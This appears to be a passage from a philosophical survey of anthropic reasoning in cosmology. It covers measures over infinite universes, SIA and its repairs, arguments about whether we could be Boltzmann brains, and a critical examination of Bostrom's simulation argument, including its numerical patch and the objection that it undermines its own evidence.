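The shape of the growing region can affect the result even when the density is bounded. Gunter discusses an example from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr, in which the special regions of an infinite plane are those within five degrees of north, south, east or west, as seen from a central point. With growing circles, the special regions' share is 40/360, or 11.1%. With growing squares, it is 8.7% if the sides face the four directions and 16.1% if the corners do. Gunter prefers circles because a square singles out certain directions for no physical reason. Averaging over every orientation of the square also gives 11.1%.

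Sometimes the limit doesn't exist. In another of Gunter's examples, populated and empty rings alternate around a central point, and each ring has the same area as everything inside it. As a circle around that point grows, the populated share of its area keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Gunter reasonably thinks our universe is unlikely to have such a large-scale structure.

Relativity is a more serious obstacle to Bostrom's method. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, point out that relativistic spacetime has no useful four-dimensional sphere. The nearest equivalent, the set of points within a given spacetime interval of the centre, generally contains infinitely many observers. The method therefore needs a rule for separating space from time. Any sensible rule would work in a static and roughly uniform universe, but choosing one for an eternally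 inflating universe is the same measure problem.

### SIA in infinite worlds

Suppose one world has M people, another has N, and your prior in the second is p. Under SIA, before you learn anything else about yourself, your credence in the second world is

pN / (pN + (1 − p)M)

Let p be one in a million and M be 10^12. If N is 10^18, your credence is 1/2, and if N is 10^24, it is 99.9999%. Your credence approaches 1 as N grows without limit, and a smaller p only means that N must be larger to give the same credence. Gunter therefore notes that SIA makes you certain the population is infinite unless you had ruled that out completely. But SIA can't help you choose between two infinite worlds, because it compares worlds by their number of observers and both numbers are infinite.

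Gunter considers replacing the number of observers with their density. This keeps some of SIA's advantages. If two theories agree about the universe but disagree about how long civilizations last, the density of people with your early birth rank is the same on both, so there is no doomsday shift. Unlike SIA, the rule gives a universe no extra credence for being large. But it still favours theories on which life is common, so the presumptuous philosopher problem could still arise for claims about how common life is.

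Volumes are difficult to compare between universes. If two universes are identical except that everything in one is half the size in each dimension, the smaller universe has eight times the density of observers, and it is hard to believe that this should affect anyone's credence. Universes with different numbers of dimensions are even harder to compare, because any three-dimensional region has zero four-dimensional volume. Gunter suggests measuring the size of a region by the information it contains.

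Another repair, called UDASSA, weights each observer-moment by the length of the shortest computer program that picks it out. Each additional bit halves the weight. For example, if an infinite row of people begins at a landmark, a simple code needs 1 bit to name the first person, 3 bits for each of the next two, 5 bits for each of the next four, and so on.

| People | Bits each | Weight each | Weight of the group |
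|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4th to 7th | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8th to 15th | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The groups continue forever, but their weights add up to 1. A row with only the first seven people has a total weight of 7/8. If we use these totals instead of SIA's head counts, the infinite row gains a factor of only 8/7 over the row of seven, so nobody becomes certain that the population is infinite.

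A drawback is that people in places that are easy to describe count for more. In this example, half the weight belongs to whoever stands next to the landmark. The choice of programming language also matters, and no fact about the people themselves determines it. A language that needs 20 more bits to pick out a person reduces that person's weight by a factor of about a million.

Page (2014), in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology*, gives late times less weight for a similar reason. Page first averages observations over the volume of space at each time, so that a universe's growth doesn't add to its weight. An endless future would still make the total infinite, so he then divides the weight of each moment by 1 + t², where t is the time in units of about 5×10^−44 seconds. This makes the total weight finite, but many other formulas would do the same.

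Unequal weights also cause problems elsewhere in probability theory. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines views on which you should consider some of your possible locations more likely than others, partly to avoid concluding that you are a Boltzmann brain. It finds that this bias leads to puzzles about when your credences should follow known chances and when you should trust the credences you expect to have later.

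### A prior over measures, or no probabilities

Dorr and Arntzenius treat the choice of measure as part of choosing a prior, and they conclude that some ways of listing infinitely many observers are better than others. Many people feel that a fair way of dividing credence among the observers should not depend on how we list them. But on an endless chessboard of black and white houses with one person in each, the natural credence that your house is black is 1/2. We can also list the houses so that every third one is black, and if every list is equally good, your credence should also be 1/3. It can't be both, so you would have to be certain in advance that no such world exists. Dorr and Arntzenius instead favor simpler lists, such as one that covers the chessboard in growing circles, over those that give 1/3, which have to make ever larger jumps across the board.

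When several simple measures disagree, Dorr and Arntzenius recommend averaging them, with more weight on the simpler ones. In one of their examples, the houses along an infinite road are 100 metres apart west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart east of it. Counting the houses within a growing sphere gives a credence of 100/101 that you live in the west, while adding equal numbers of houses on each side gives 1/2. With equal weights, the average is about 75%. Using only the first measure would make living in the east strong evidence that the road was not laid out this way, which Dorr and Arntzenius find dogmatic.

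Evidence then largely determines how much weight each measure gets. Suppose you start with 90% of the weight on a measure that gives your observations a probability of 10^−30, and 10% on one that gives them a probability of 10^−3. After updating, the first measure has less than one part in 10^26 of the weight. This is roughly what cosmologists did when they dropped the proper-time cutoff but kept eternal inflation. The physicist Paul Steinhardt thinks the need for a measure shows that inflation predicts nothing by itself. Dorr and Arntzenius think a theory has a serious problem only if every simple measure makes our observations extremely improbable, and nobody has shown this for eternal inflation.

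This approach is sensible, but it needs a standard of simplicity that nobody has stated precisely. Dorr and Arntzenius admit that simplicity is not enough, since counting rocks as observers is also simple. *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) more ambitiously tries to derive the measure from priors that add as little information as possible, but it still ends with "essentially just two possibilities" for those priors.

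Norton keeps the idea that Dorr and Arntzenius reject and gives up probability instead. His example is a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. If the labels on the tickets make no difference, the winning number is as likely to be a multiple of 1,000 as to be odd, because relabelling can turn one set of tickets into the other. But the probability of a multiple of 1,000 would have to be 1/1000 and the probability of an odd number 1/2, so probabilities cannot describe this lottery. Norton concludes that a weaker logic applies, in which chances do not add up in the usual way. It still allows some predictions, such as that the winning number will be greater than a million.

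This logic, applied to pocket universes, gives the same chance to almost every mixture of pockets like ours and pockets unlike ours, so our observations cannot count for or against eternal inflation. Norton accepts this result. Whether we should accept it depends on whether pockets resemble lottery tickets. Tickets have no order apart from their labels, but pockets have positions in spacetime, and Dorr and Arntzenius can argue that these positions are a good reason to prefer some ways of counting. Norton's best reply is that there are many ways to slice spacetime and physics gives no reason to prefer any of them.

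Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, leave such questions unanswered for a different reason. They argue that every probability we use successfully comes from quantum physics. Even a coin toss is random because quantum effects in the fluid around nerve cells change the timing of the flip by about a millisecond, enough to alter the coin's rotation by half a turn. No quantum process determines which of several identical copies you are, so in their view there is no probability that you are a particular one. This view is close to Adlam's, and both avoid the measure problem, but physicists who adopt them lose a way of testing theories that predict many copies of us.

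Cosmology therefore only partly satisfies critics of arbitrary ensembles. Some measures are worse than others, since we can reject the proper-time cutoff for making a false prediction, just as we would reject a theory of gravity that made one. But several measures fit what we have observed and can still give different answers about what we haven't, such as the fraction of all observers who are simulated. Anyone whose argument needs one of these measures has to defend that choice on grounds other than observation.

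## Checking whether a conclusion destroys its own evidence

A Boltzmann brain could have exactly your memories, including memories of learning cosmology, yet Linde takes it as obvious in his test for measures that we are not Boltzmann brains. Before asking how to respond, we need to know why anyone expects these brains to exist.

### Where Boltzmann brains come from

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter look the same on a large scale. Gas spread through a box has more entropy than gas squeezed into one corner, because many more arrangements of the molecules count as spread out. Randomly moving molecules therefore almost always spread out, but if you leave the box alone for long enough, they will gather in the corner again. The probability of a fall in entropy of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so small falls are far more common than large ones.

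In the 1890s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that everything we see might be a fluctuation of this kind in an old and otherwise dead universe. But in 1931 Arthur Eddington pointed out that producing one physicist requires a much smaller fall in entropy than producing a galaxy, so a physicist in Boltzmann's universe should expect to find disorder everywhere else. The smallest fluctuation that can think is roughly a lone brain, which is how Boltzmann brains got their name.

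Most physicists now explain the order around us by the Past Hypothesis, the claim that the universe began with very low entropy. The basic laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they cannot by themselves explain why ice melts in hot coffee but never forms in it (Chen 2020, *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*). A low-entropy beginning can explain this, but it doesn't prevent later fluctuations. If the energy of empty space stays constant, the universe will expand forever and approach an almost empty state about 10^−29 degrees above absolute zero. It would then resemble the box of gas.

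Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates how often brains would form there. A brain with 6×10^23 protons and neutrons would use up the energy of about 10^66 particles of the faint remaining radiation. Entropy would fall by about the same number, so the rate is about e^(−10^66). This is so small that measuring it per second or per billion years makes no practical difference. Carroll compares two universes, each the size of our observable universe.

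| How long the universe lasts | Ordinary observers | Boltzmann brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 seconds | Between 10^11 and 10^124 | Practically none |
| e^(10^122) seconds | Between 10^11 and 10^124 | About e^(10^122) |

*Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani, 2026) describes a universe that returns exactly to its starting state and repeats. Ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains in it only if each cycle lasts no longer than about e^(10^66), in any familiar unit of time. This limit is the reciprocal of the rate at which Boltzmann brains form. In an infinite universe, the comparison also requires a cutoff.

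Boltzmann brains may never form. Carroll argues that empty space may settle into a quantum state in which nothing ever happens, or decay into a different state before any brains appear. Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, consider the more troubling possibility that brains occur as vacuum fluctuations even at zero temperature. They put the probability of a one-kilogram brain at about e^(−10^50) for a vacuum fluctuation and e^(−10^69) for a thermal one. But a vacuum brain could never send out a lasting signal, and Davenport and Olum are not satisfied with either including such brains in the reference class or leaving them out.

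Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, describes the same universe as one in which space stays fixed and all masses grow. Heavier brains are exponentially rarer, so in this description ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains rather than the reverse. However, Shimon also holds that no measurement can distinguish this description from the usual one, and it is hard to see how a change of description could alter the number of brains that form.

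### The sceptical argument

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, set out the argument in two steps:

1. Accept the cosmology that best fits the evidence. Suppose it implies that nearly everyone with experiences exactly like yours is a Boltzmann brain.
2. Treat yourself as a random draw from the people with those experiences, and conclude that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

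Narrowing the reference class blocked the doomsday argument, but it doesn't help here, because this argument already uses the minimal class.

Davenport and Olum suggest waiting one second to see if you still exist. Most Boltzmann brains vanish almost at once, so if you are still here, the prediction that you are one seems to have failed. Carroll replies that in a universe full of fluctuations, most observers who *remember* waiting a second are fluctuations too. The same is true of observers who remember checking that the background radiation is still there.

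### Carroll's answer: the belief is unstable

Carroll agrees that something has gone wrong, but he thinks the problem is that the conclusion undermines its own evidence. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your knowledge of physics came together by chance and has no connection to how the universe works, so you have no reason to believe the cosmology that convinced you that you are one. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, because it cannot be both true and justifiably believed. Since no observation could count against it, he recommends giving any cosmology dominated by Boltzmann brains a prior at or very near zero.

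Carroll rejects keeping the cosmology and assuming that we are among its ordinary observers, because this sorts observers by whether their memories are accurate, which they have no way to know.

Matthew Kotzen and Ron Avni have criticized the appeal to instability, and Dogramaci and Schoenfield find their criticisms compelling. Carroll himself concedes that an unstable theory might be true. Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argue that if you were sure you were an ordinary observer, believing in a universe full of Boltzmann brains would be stable, because you could trust what you saw through your telescopes. But a near-zero prior would still stop you from believing in it, so instability cannot be the reason for that prior.

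The philosopher David Wallace reaches Carroll's conclusion without relying on instability. Wallace separates what you have directly, such as textbooks and memories of reading them, from the experimental results that they report. Let *r* be your credence that the reports are reliable, and *s* what that credence would be if the theory were true. The reports can be unreliable while the theory is true, or unreliable while it is false, so the first possibility cannot be more probable than the two together:

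(credence in the theory) × (1 − s) ≤ 1 − r

If *r* is 99% and *s* is 1%, consistency requires your credence in the theory to be at most 0.01/0.99, or about 1%, whatever the reports contain.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield note two limits to the proof. First, a sceptic who thinks that the evidence for Boltzmann brains should destroy our trust in the reports will not accept that *r* is high. Second, the proof needs a gap between reports and results, and there might not be one if we could look up and see a sky full of brains.

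### The Bayesian answer

Dogramaci and Schoenfield accept the cosmology but reject the second step. They assume that before you learned modern cosmology, you were justified in thinking you were an ordinary observer. Suppose your prior odds of being a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100, which they consider far too high. To make the odds even, your evidence would have to be 100 times as likely if you are a Boltzmann brain as if you are an ordinary observer. They argue that it is less likely if you are a Boltzmann brain.

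If your evidence is what your experience is like, its coherence counts against your being a Boltzmann brain. An ordinary observer's experiences have to fit a possible environment, while a Boltzmann brain could experience any jumble of sensations, each as likely as any other. Suppose Boltzmann brains have 1,000 times as many equally likely possible experiences as ordinary observers do. Having this particular experience then lowers the odds that you are a Boltzmann brain from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

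Some Boltzmann brains do have coherent experiences. With the same numbers, the probability that you are one of these rises by about 1%, but only because your experience has ruled out all the incoherent brains. The probability that you are a Boltzmann brain of any kind falls about a thousandfold.

On another view, your evidence is about the things around you, such as "there is an apple here". A Boltzmann brain is most likely surrounded by empty space, so this evidence also favours your being an ordinary observer. The word "here" is essential, because a universe full of fluctuations will contain an apple somewhere.

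Dogramaci and Schoenfield support this with an urn version of the black and white beards case. An urn holds three marbles, at least one red and at least one blue, and you know that other people have already drawn both colours. Drawing a red marble yourself still raises your credence that most of the marbles are red from 1/2 to 2/3, so you must have learned that *this* draw was red.

Evidence can support one claim, and that claim can support another, without the evidence supporting the second claim. On a roulette wheel, learning that the ball landed on 1 or 2 supports "2 or 3", and "2 or 3" supports "3 or 4", but "1 or 2" rules out "3 or 4". The sceptical argument is tempting because its two steps seem to combine. Astronomical evidence may support a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and living in such a universe makes it more likely that you are one, but it does not follow that the astronomical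 evidence makes it more likely that you are one.

### Is indifference to blame?

The second step relies on indifference, the equal-credence rule that Elga applied to Monday and Tuesday in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that this rule has absurd results.

They combine it with the premise that if you are a Boltzmann brain, your credence that most observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains should be below 1/2. A Boltzmann brain's experiences are random, so they cannot raise the low prior probability of a universe dominated by such brains. It follows that no evidence could bring your credence in such a universe up to 1/2, even if you were certain that you were an ordinary observer. But an ordinary observer with working telescopes should surely be able to discover what the universe contains.

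The premise is weaker than it looks. Even if a Boltzmann brain's experiences are worthless as evidence, the fact that you are a Boltzmann brain would still be evidence for a long-lived universe, because Carroll's short-lived universe contains practically no Boltzmann brains. Suppose your prior for a long-lived universe is one in a million, and that in a short-lived one at most one observer in a trillion would be a Boltzmann brain. If you learned that you were a Boltzmann brain, the odds would become at least a million to one for the long-lived universe. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply that one data point cannot make a very improbable hypothesis much more probable, but it can when the rival hypothesis makes that data point almost impossible.

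They also derive a result without this premise. Under indifference, your credence in a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains must be lower if you are an ordinary observer than if you are a Boltzmann brain. This is much less surprising given that being a Boltzmann brain would make such a universe nearly certain.

A smaller example shows a drawback of indifference. Two theories start at even odds. Both contain one ordinary observer with your evidence, and the second also contains 99 Boltzmann brains with the same evidence. You later learn from a reliable source that you are the ordinary observer.

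| | Second theory, at first | You are a Boltzmann brain | Second theory, once you know you are ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference with SSA, minimal class | 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Indifference with SIA | 99% | 98% | 50% |
| Dogramaci and Schoenfield | 50% | Very low | About 50% |

The 1% in the first row is the Incubator result with "ordinary observer" in place of "Room 1". SIA avoids this result but leaves you almost certain at first that you are a Boltzmann brain. Dogramaci and Schoenfield avoid both problems by giving up indifference. Suppose you are 90% confident in a cosmology dominated by Boltzmann brains and less than 1% confident that you are one. Then, given that cosmology, your credence that you are one can be at most 1.1%. Yet nearly everyone with your evidence in that cosmology would be a Boltzmann brain, so nearly everyone who reasoned as you do would be wrong.

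Dogramaci and Schoenfield answer that "I" and "a random duplicate of me" are not interchangeable. If I am a Boltzmann brain, my evidence is noise, but if a random duplicate of me is one, my evidence may still be good. My credence that I am a Boltzmann brain can therefore differ from my credence that a random duplicate of me is one, but the first ends up low because it started low. Their answer should satisfy people who already had a reason to think they were ordinary observers, but it gives sceptics about that starting point no new reason to accept it.

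Evidence could also support the conclusion that you are being deceived. In an example from Kotzen, a ticker tape runs across your field of vision with a message that you are in the Matrix. You would be much more likely to have that experience if you were being deceived, so you should take it seriously.

### Records and the laws inferred from them

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, find a circularity at an earlier stage. The usual argument starts from the laws of physics and our present data, and shows that the data most probably came from a recent fluctuation. But laws relate what happens at different times, so we cannot learn them from data from a single moment. We learned them by trusting records of past experiments.

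If we trust the records, we have reason to believe the laws, but we must also accept that entropy was lower in the past, because records form reliably only when entropy is increasing. In that case, we are not Boltzmann brains. Otherwise, we have no reason to believe the laws the argument depends on. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the argument to convicting a man on the basis of one security video while ignoring a second that shows someone else firing the gun.

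Rovelli and Wolpert say the question is how probable we should think it is that we are Boltzmann brains, which depends on what we have reason to rely on. This is their reply to the objection that the laws might be true whether or not we have grounds for believing them.

Rovelli and Wolpert acknowledge that their argument does not rule out that we are fluctuations. Suppose the world fluctuated into existence exactly 500 years ago and entropy has increased ever since. Our memories and experiments would then be reliable, so the hypothesis does not contradict itself. Rovelli and Wolpert set it aside because no data could confirm or refute it. Chen takes such rivals more seriously, arguing that once physicists add self-locating probabilities to the Past Hypothesis to say where in history we are, a defender of fluctuations can do the same. The resulting theory of "Boltzmann bubbles" is easier to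 believe than the lone-brain version, and our current evidence cannot distinguish it from the standard account. Chen argues that neither simplicity nor the charge of self-undermining decides between the two.

### Induction instead of counting

Two papers from 2026 approach the problem through prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) starts from machine learning theorems showing that no method can learn from data without some initial bias. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in that range, and you have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. If you consider every possible rule equally likely, you have learned nothing about what it does to 0. The natural guess is that it turns 0 into 0, but just as many of the rules that fit the examples turn 0 into 9.

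Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the Boltzmann brain problem is a case of this. Someone might know all the laws of physics and the starting contents of one gigabyte of memory, but consider every arrangement of the rest of the universe equally likely. Whatever they then observe, their picture of the universe can differ from complete disorder by at most one gigabyte of information. They would expect chaos just beyond what they had seen, even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains. On this view, the uniform prior causes the problem, and a cosmology should not be judged by counting its Boltzmann brains.

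One proposal is to use a universal inductive prior, which gives more weight to patterns that a shorter computer program can produce. It resembles UDASSA, but it assigns weights to sequences of observations. A program that has matched your experience so far can keep running without further instructions. A program that matches it until now and then switches to noise must also specify when to switch. If that takes 40 extra bits, the second program has about a trillionth of the weight of the first. You should therefore expect the next minute to be ordinary, however many Boltzmann brains exist.

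This approach conflicts with that of a 2025 paper by Wolpert and colleagues, which starts from coarse information about two moments, the Big Bang and the present. Ebtekar and colleagues object that nobody can observe those moments directly. They also doubt that the circular dependence between records and laws explains much, since being given the true laws should not make anyone's predictions worse.

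The physicist Markus Müller turns the same kind of prior into a theory of what exists. He defends it in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026) against the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes that an external physical world is fundamental. Müller believes that your "self state", a pattern that includes your experiences and memories, is fundamental instead. In his theory, a law gives the probability of each possible next state, and more compressible continuations are more likely. The physical world is a regularity that emerges from these transitions. Müller says you are neither an ordinary observer nor a Boltzmann brain, just as the number five is neither the fingers on your left hand nor those on your right. You can still ask what you will experience next, and his answer is "business as usual".

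McQueen asks what these probabilities are probabilities *of*. If a self moves from state to state, there must be a definite number of selves, and the states they leave behind seem to have no self in them. If selves are only collections of states, something has to connect the states, and Müller has removed the space and time that would normally do so. Müller replies that the theory needs no selves, and that quantum physics also makes successful predictions although physicists disagree about what its probabilities mean. But many people can test quantum predictions over many trials, and Müller agrees that his own often can't be tested this way, so the comparison helps him only a little.

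McQueen's other objection is that a self state may contain information its owner is unaware of. The nervous system of an insect crawling towards the edge of a table may carry information about the edge that makes its fall predictable, even if the insect is unaware of it. A Boltzmann brain might likewise carry traces of the void around it, which would make its disintegration the likely next experience. Müller answers that in nearly all Boltzmann brains, the brain and its surroundings are independent accidents, so the brain contains almost no information about what comes next. This is a good answer to the objection as McQueen states it, but Müller accepts that the theory still has to explain how people should make predictions when they can access only part of their own state.

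One can prefer induction to counting without accepting Müller's idealism, as Ebtekar and colleagues do. The drawback is a bias towards short programs, which depends on the choice of programming language, as UDASSA does, although that choice matters less as data accumulate. Someone who thinks that we are one of the brains or one of the people, but don't know which, can also still ask how likely each is. A forecast of ordinary experience leaves that question open unless one agrees with Müller that it has no answer.

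### A test for other arguments

These authors disagree about which premise to give up, but their work suggests a check that applies to any argument that counts observers:

1. Identify the evidence for the population estimate.
2. Suppose that the conclusion is true.
3. Ask whether that evidence would still be reliable.

Wallace's inequality caps your credence in the conclusion at (1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*), where *r* is your present credence that the evidence is reliable and *s* is that credence on the assumption that the conclusion is true. If *s* is at least *r*, the inequality sets no limit.

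| Conclusion | Evidence for the population estimate | If the conclusion is true | Limit when r is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a Boltzmann brain | Remembered physics and astronomy | The memories are accidents, so s is perhaps 1% | About 1% |
| The world fluctuated into existence 500 years ago | Recent experiments, and signs of a much older universe | The experiments stand but the signs of age mislead, so s is perhaps 50% | 2% |
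| Humanity will die out soon | Records of past births, and estimates of how many people could live later | Nothing changes, so s is 99% | None |

An argument that fails the test may still have a true conclusion, but it no longer gives us a reason to believe that conclusion. The doomsday argument passes, so anyone who rejects it has to object to its reference class or its use of SSA. Intermediate cases need the most care, because a conclusion can discredit some of the evidence and leave the rest intact. For example, people in a computer simulation might be wrong about what their world is made of and still be right about what computers can do.

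## Testing the simulation argument

The simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003, rests on an estimate of how much computing an advanced civilization could do, so it matters what simulated people could know about computers. Bostrom assumes that simulated people could be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilization could run huge numbers of ancestor simulations, which recreate its own early history in enough detail to contain such people.

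According to Bostrom's estimates, which Carlsmith quotes, simulating all of human history so far would take at most about 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, enough for a million such histories every second. The simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, show distant stars in little detail, and edit the memories of anyone who noticed a mistake, so they would not have to reproduce the whole universe.

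Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Extinction: almost no civilizations at our stage survive to reach technological maturity.
2. Abstinence: almost no mature civilizations run many ancestor simulations.
3. Simulation: we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

He thinks we have no strong evidence for or against any of the three. He therefore gives the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation run by another civilization, a "substantial probability" but prefers not to put a number on it.

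### The formula and its patch

Let f_p be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that reach maturity, f_i the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. For every real person at our stage there are then f_p × f_i × N simulated people, so the simulated fraction of people with experiences like ours is

f_sim = (f_p × f_i × N) / (f_p × f_i × N + 1)

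Suppose 10% of civilizations mature (f_p = 0.1), 1% of those run ancestor simulations (f_i = 0.01), and each of these runs a million (N = 1,000,000). Then there are 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated people for every real one, and the simulated fraction, f_sim, is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. One planet-sized computer could run a million simulations in a second, so N could be far larger. f_sim can stay low only if f_p or f_i is tiny, meaning that nearly all civilizations die out before maturing or nearly all mature ones choose not to run ancestor simulations.

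Bostrom then needs a restricted indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing about your own experiences makes them more or less likely to be simulated, your credence that you are simulated should be x.

*A patch for the simulation argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki 2011) corrected a mistake in the argument's formula for the fraction of people who are simulated. The original formula works only if the civilizations that run simulations have early populations about as large as those of other civilizations. In an extreme example from Carlsmith, one civilization has 10 people before it matures and then runs 1,000 simulations of them, while another has a billion people and runs none. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 500/501, but the true figure is about 1 in 100,000.

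One of the two patches adds the assumption that the length of the early phase does not vary vastly between civilizations. Moderate differences have little effect on the argument. In the case with 1,000 simulated people per real person, if the simulating civilizations had early populations only a hundredth of the average, the ratio would fall to 10 and the simulated fraction to 91%. The other patch uses evidence about our own place in history to infer that most people with experiences like ours are simulated. According to *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, both patched versions still contain errors, and much of their force comes from vague words for "very many" and "very few". Using explicit numbers avoids the vagueness but leaves open the question of who should be counted.

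### Changing the class

The conclusion of the doomsday argument changes if we include distant descendants in the reference class. Bostrom's principle avoids this problem because it covers only people with experiences like ours, to whom it seems that technological maturity has not yet been reached. We can therefore apply it without deciding whether chimpanzees, bacteria or posthumans are observers.

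In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) treats the reference class as something we can stipulate. For example, if you smoke and one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, your chance of developing it is about 1/15, provided nothing else you know is relevant. You could use a different class if you knew the frequency in it and had little other relevant evidence.

It is hard to find a reference class that is mostly simulated and also leaves you with no further evidence about whether you are simulated. If the class contains only people with exactly your experiences, you have no further evidence to consider, but you also have little reason to think that simulated copies of you outnumber you. A class of everyone who has ever lived could easily be mostly simulated, but much of what you know about yourself might help to show whether you are. The class of people with experiences of the early twenty-first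 century is a compromise, and a reasonable one if the simulators are recreating their own past.

Bostrom allows that simulators could create people very unlike their own ancestors, and says it is less clear that an indifference principle would apply to them. Carlsmith imagines a trusted world government that announces it will never simulate humans but will run a billion simulations of squid-people civilizations. It seems safe for someone in that world who has hands and no tentacles to conclude that they are not simulated.

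Carlsmith doubts that people who expect to simulate squid can safely infer from being human that they are not simulated. Being human shows that you are not one of the simulated squid, but perhaps lions are simulating humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid. If "humans simulate squid" and "lions simulate humans" were equally likely beforehand, you could not tell which kind of world you live in from the fact that you are human.

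This reply avoids the question of whether squid are in your reference class, but it requires a prior over which species simulate which, and that prior is at least as arbitrary as a reference class. The argument needs to assume much less for ancestor simulations, in which the simulated people resemble the real ones by design. Carlsmith says he has no principled way to draw a line between the two cases, and that applying the argument to squid is somewhat counterintuitive.

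### Changing the principle

Under the restricted indifference principle, your credence that you are simulated, given a particular world, should equal the fraction of people like you who are simulated in that world. The principle doesn't determine how much credence to give a world with many simulations. SSA and SIA assign different credences to such a world.

Suppose a world with no simulations is as likely as a world with 1,000 simulated people for each real one, and both have the same number of real people at our stage. Under SSA, if the reference class is people with experiences like ours, your existence favours neither world. Your credence that you are simulated is therefore 1/2 × 1,000/1,001, or just under 50%. Under SIA, the world with simulations has 1,001 times as many people who could be you, so your credence that you are simulated is 1,000/1,002, or about 99.8%.

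With a wider reference class, SSA's answer depends on *why* there are no simulations. Suppose that a mature civilization eventually has a million citizens for each person who lived at our stage, and that the reference class includes these citizens.

| | If the rival world has no simulations because of extinction | If it has none because of abstinence |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, people with experiences like ours | 50% | 50% |
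| SSA, everyone including mature civilizations | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| SIA | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the middle row, the evidence is that you are not a citizen of a mature civilization. That is true of everyone in a world where civilizations die young, but of only about one person in a thousand in the world with simulations, and one in a million in the world where civilizations mature but run no simulations. Carlsmith compares the first two worlds, without numbers, to show how SSA could count against simulations. This is the same reasoning as the doomsday argument, so anyone who rejected a wide reference class there should also reject the middle row.

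Critics have used the difference between the other two rows to object to Bostrom and to the philosopher David Chalmers, who has put the chance that we are simulated at roughly 25%. Both reach moderate figures because they first use ordinary evidence to set their credence in a world full of simulations, and then divide that credence among the people in it. The same procedure gives the halfer answer of 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, but the orthodox answer is 1/3. If Beauty woke once on heads and 1,001 times on tails, a thirder would have a credence of 1,001/1,002 in tails. By the same reasoning, with people in place of awakenings, a thirder who gives a world full of simulations any sizeable prior should be almost certain of being simulated.

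One response is to reject the orthodox answer, and Bostrom has defended a version of the double-halfer position. Another is to say that the cases differ, because Beauty had a credence on Sunday that she could update, while nobody has a credence before they exist. But Neal's example of the sailor's child leads to the thirder's answer without any earlier credence or memory loss. The critics therefore see the difference as a problem for theories of self-location that only work for someone who gains information over time.

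Their argument is valid, but it doesn't establish the thirder position. SIA's near-certainty that simulations are run is another case of the Presumptuous Philosopher, but SSA with the narrow reference class also has an awkward result. If you learned that you were real, your credence that nobody ever runs simulations would jump from 50% to 99.9%, even if a fair coin decided whether anyone would run them.

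### Does the conclusion undermine its own evidence?

People inside a simulation have never seen the computers that run it, and their physics describes the simulated world, which could be quite different from the real one. Suppose you are 99% confident that mature civilizations in unsimulated reality could run vast numbers of simulations, but would be only 50% confident if you knew you were simulated. Wallace's inequality then limits your credence in being simulated to 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

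Carlsmith finds the same tension from the other direction. If you are 99% confident in the computing estimates, and give a credence of 1/3 to being simulated if they are correct, then you must be at least 97% confident in them on the assumption that you are simulated. That is a lot of confidence, since on that assumption you have never observed the world outside the simulation.

Bostrom replies in his FAQ that at least one of the three alternatives holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are in one, then simulations are possible and the simulation alternative is true. If we are not, then our evidence about computers is sound and the original reasoning still applies.

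This defends the disjunction well, because "we are simulated" is one of the possibilities it allows. It does not support the simulation hypothesis on its own, and someone with the credences above still has to keep their credence in that hypothesis below 2% or change one of the others.

Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, raises a different objection, that the argument assumes we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation but not about our own physical constitution. Both kinds of evidence come from ordinary observation. If we can trust physics about what a planet-sized computer could do, it is unclear why we cannot also trust the biological evidence that we are made of cells. Birch accepts that unusual circumstances could justify trusting one and not the other, but denies that we are in such circumstances.

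Bostrom's division of cases does not answer Birch's objection that we can apply the indifference principle only if we have no good evidence that our bodies are unsimulated. In the case where we are not simulated, Bostrom has to show that extinction or abstinence is probable. But we could instead be real people whose descendants will run a great many simulations, and only the indifference principle makes that improbable.

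### Thomas's argument from expected frequencies

Thomas tries to answer both objections by changing the premise. The new premise is that the *expected* ratio of simulated to real people is high on the assumption that we are real, so we need not believe that simulated people actually outnumber real ones. On that assumption, our evidence does describe the bottom level of reality, so the self-undermining objection does not apply.

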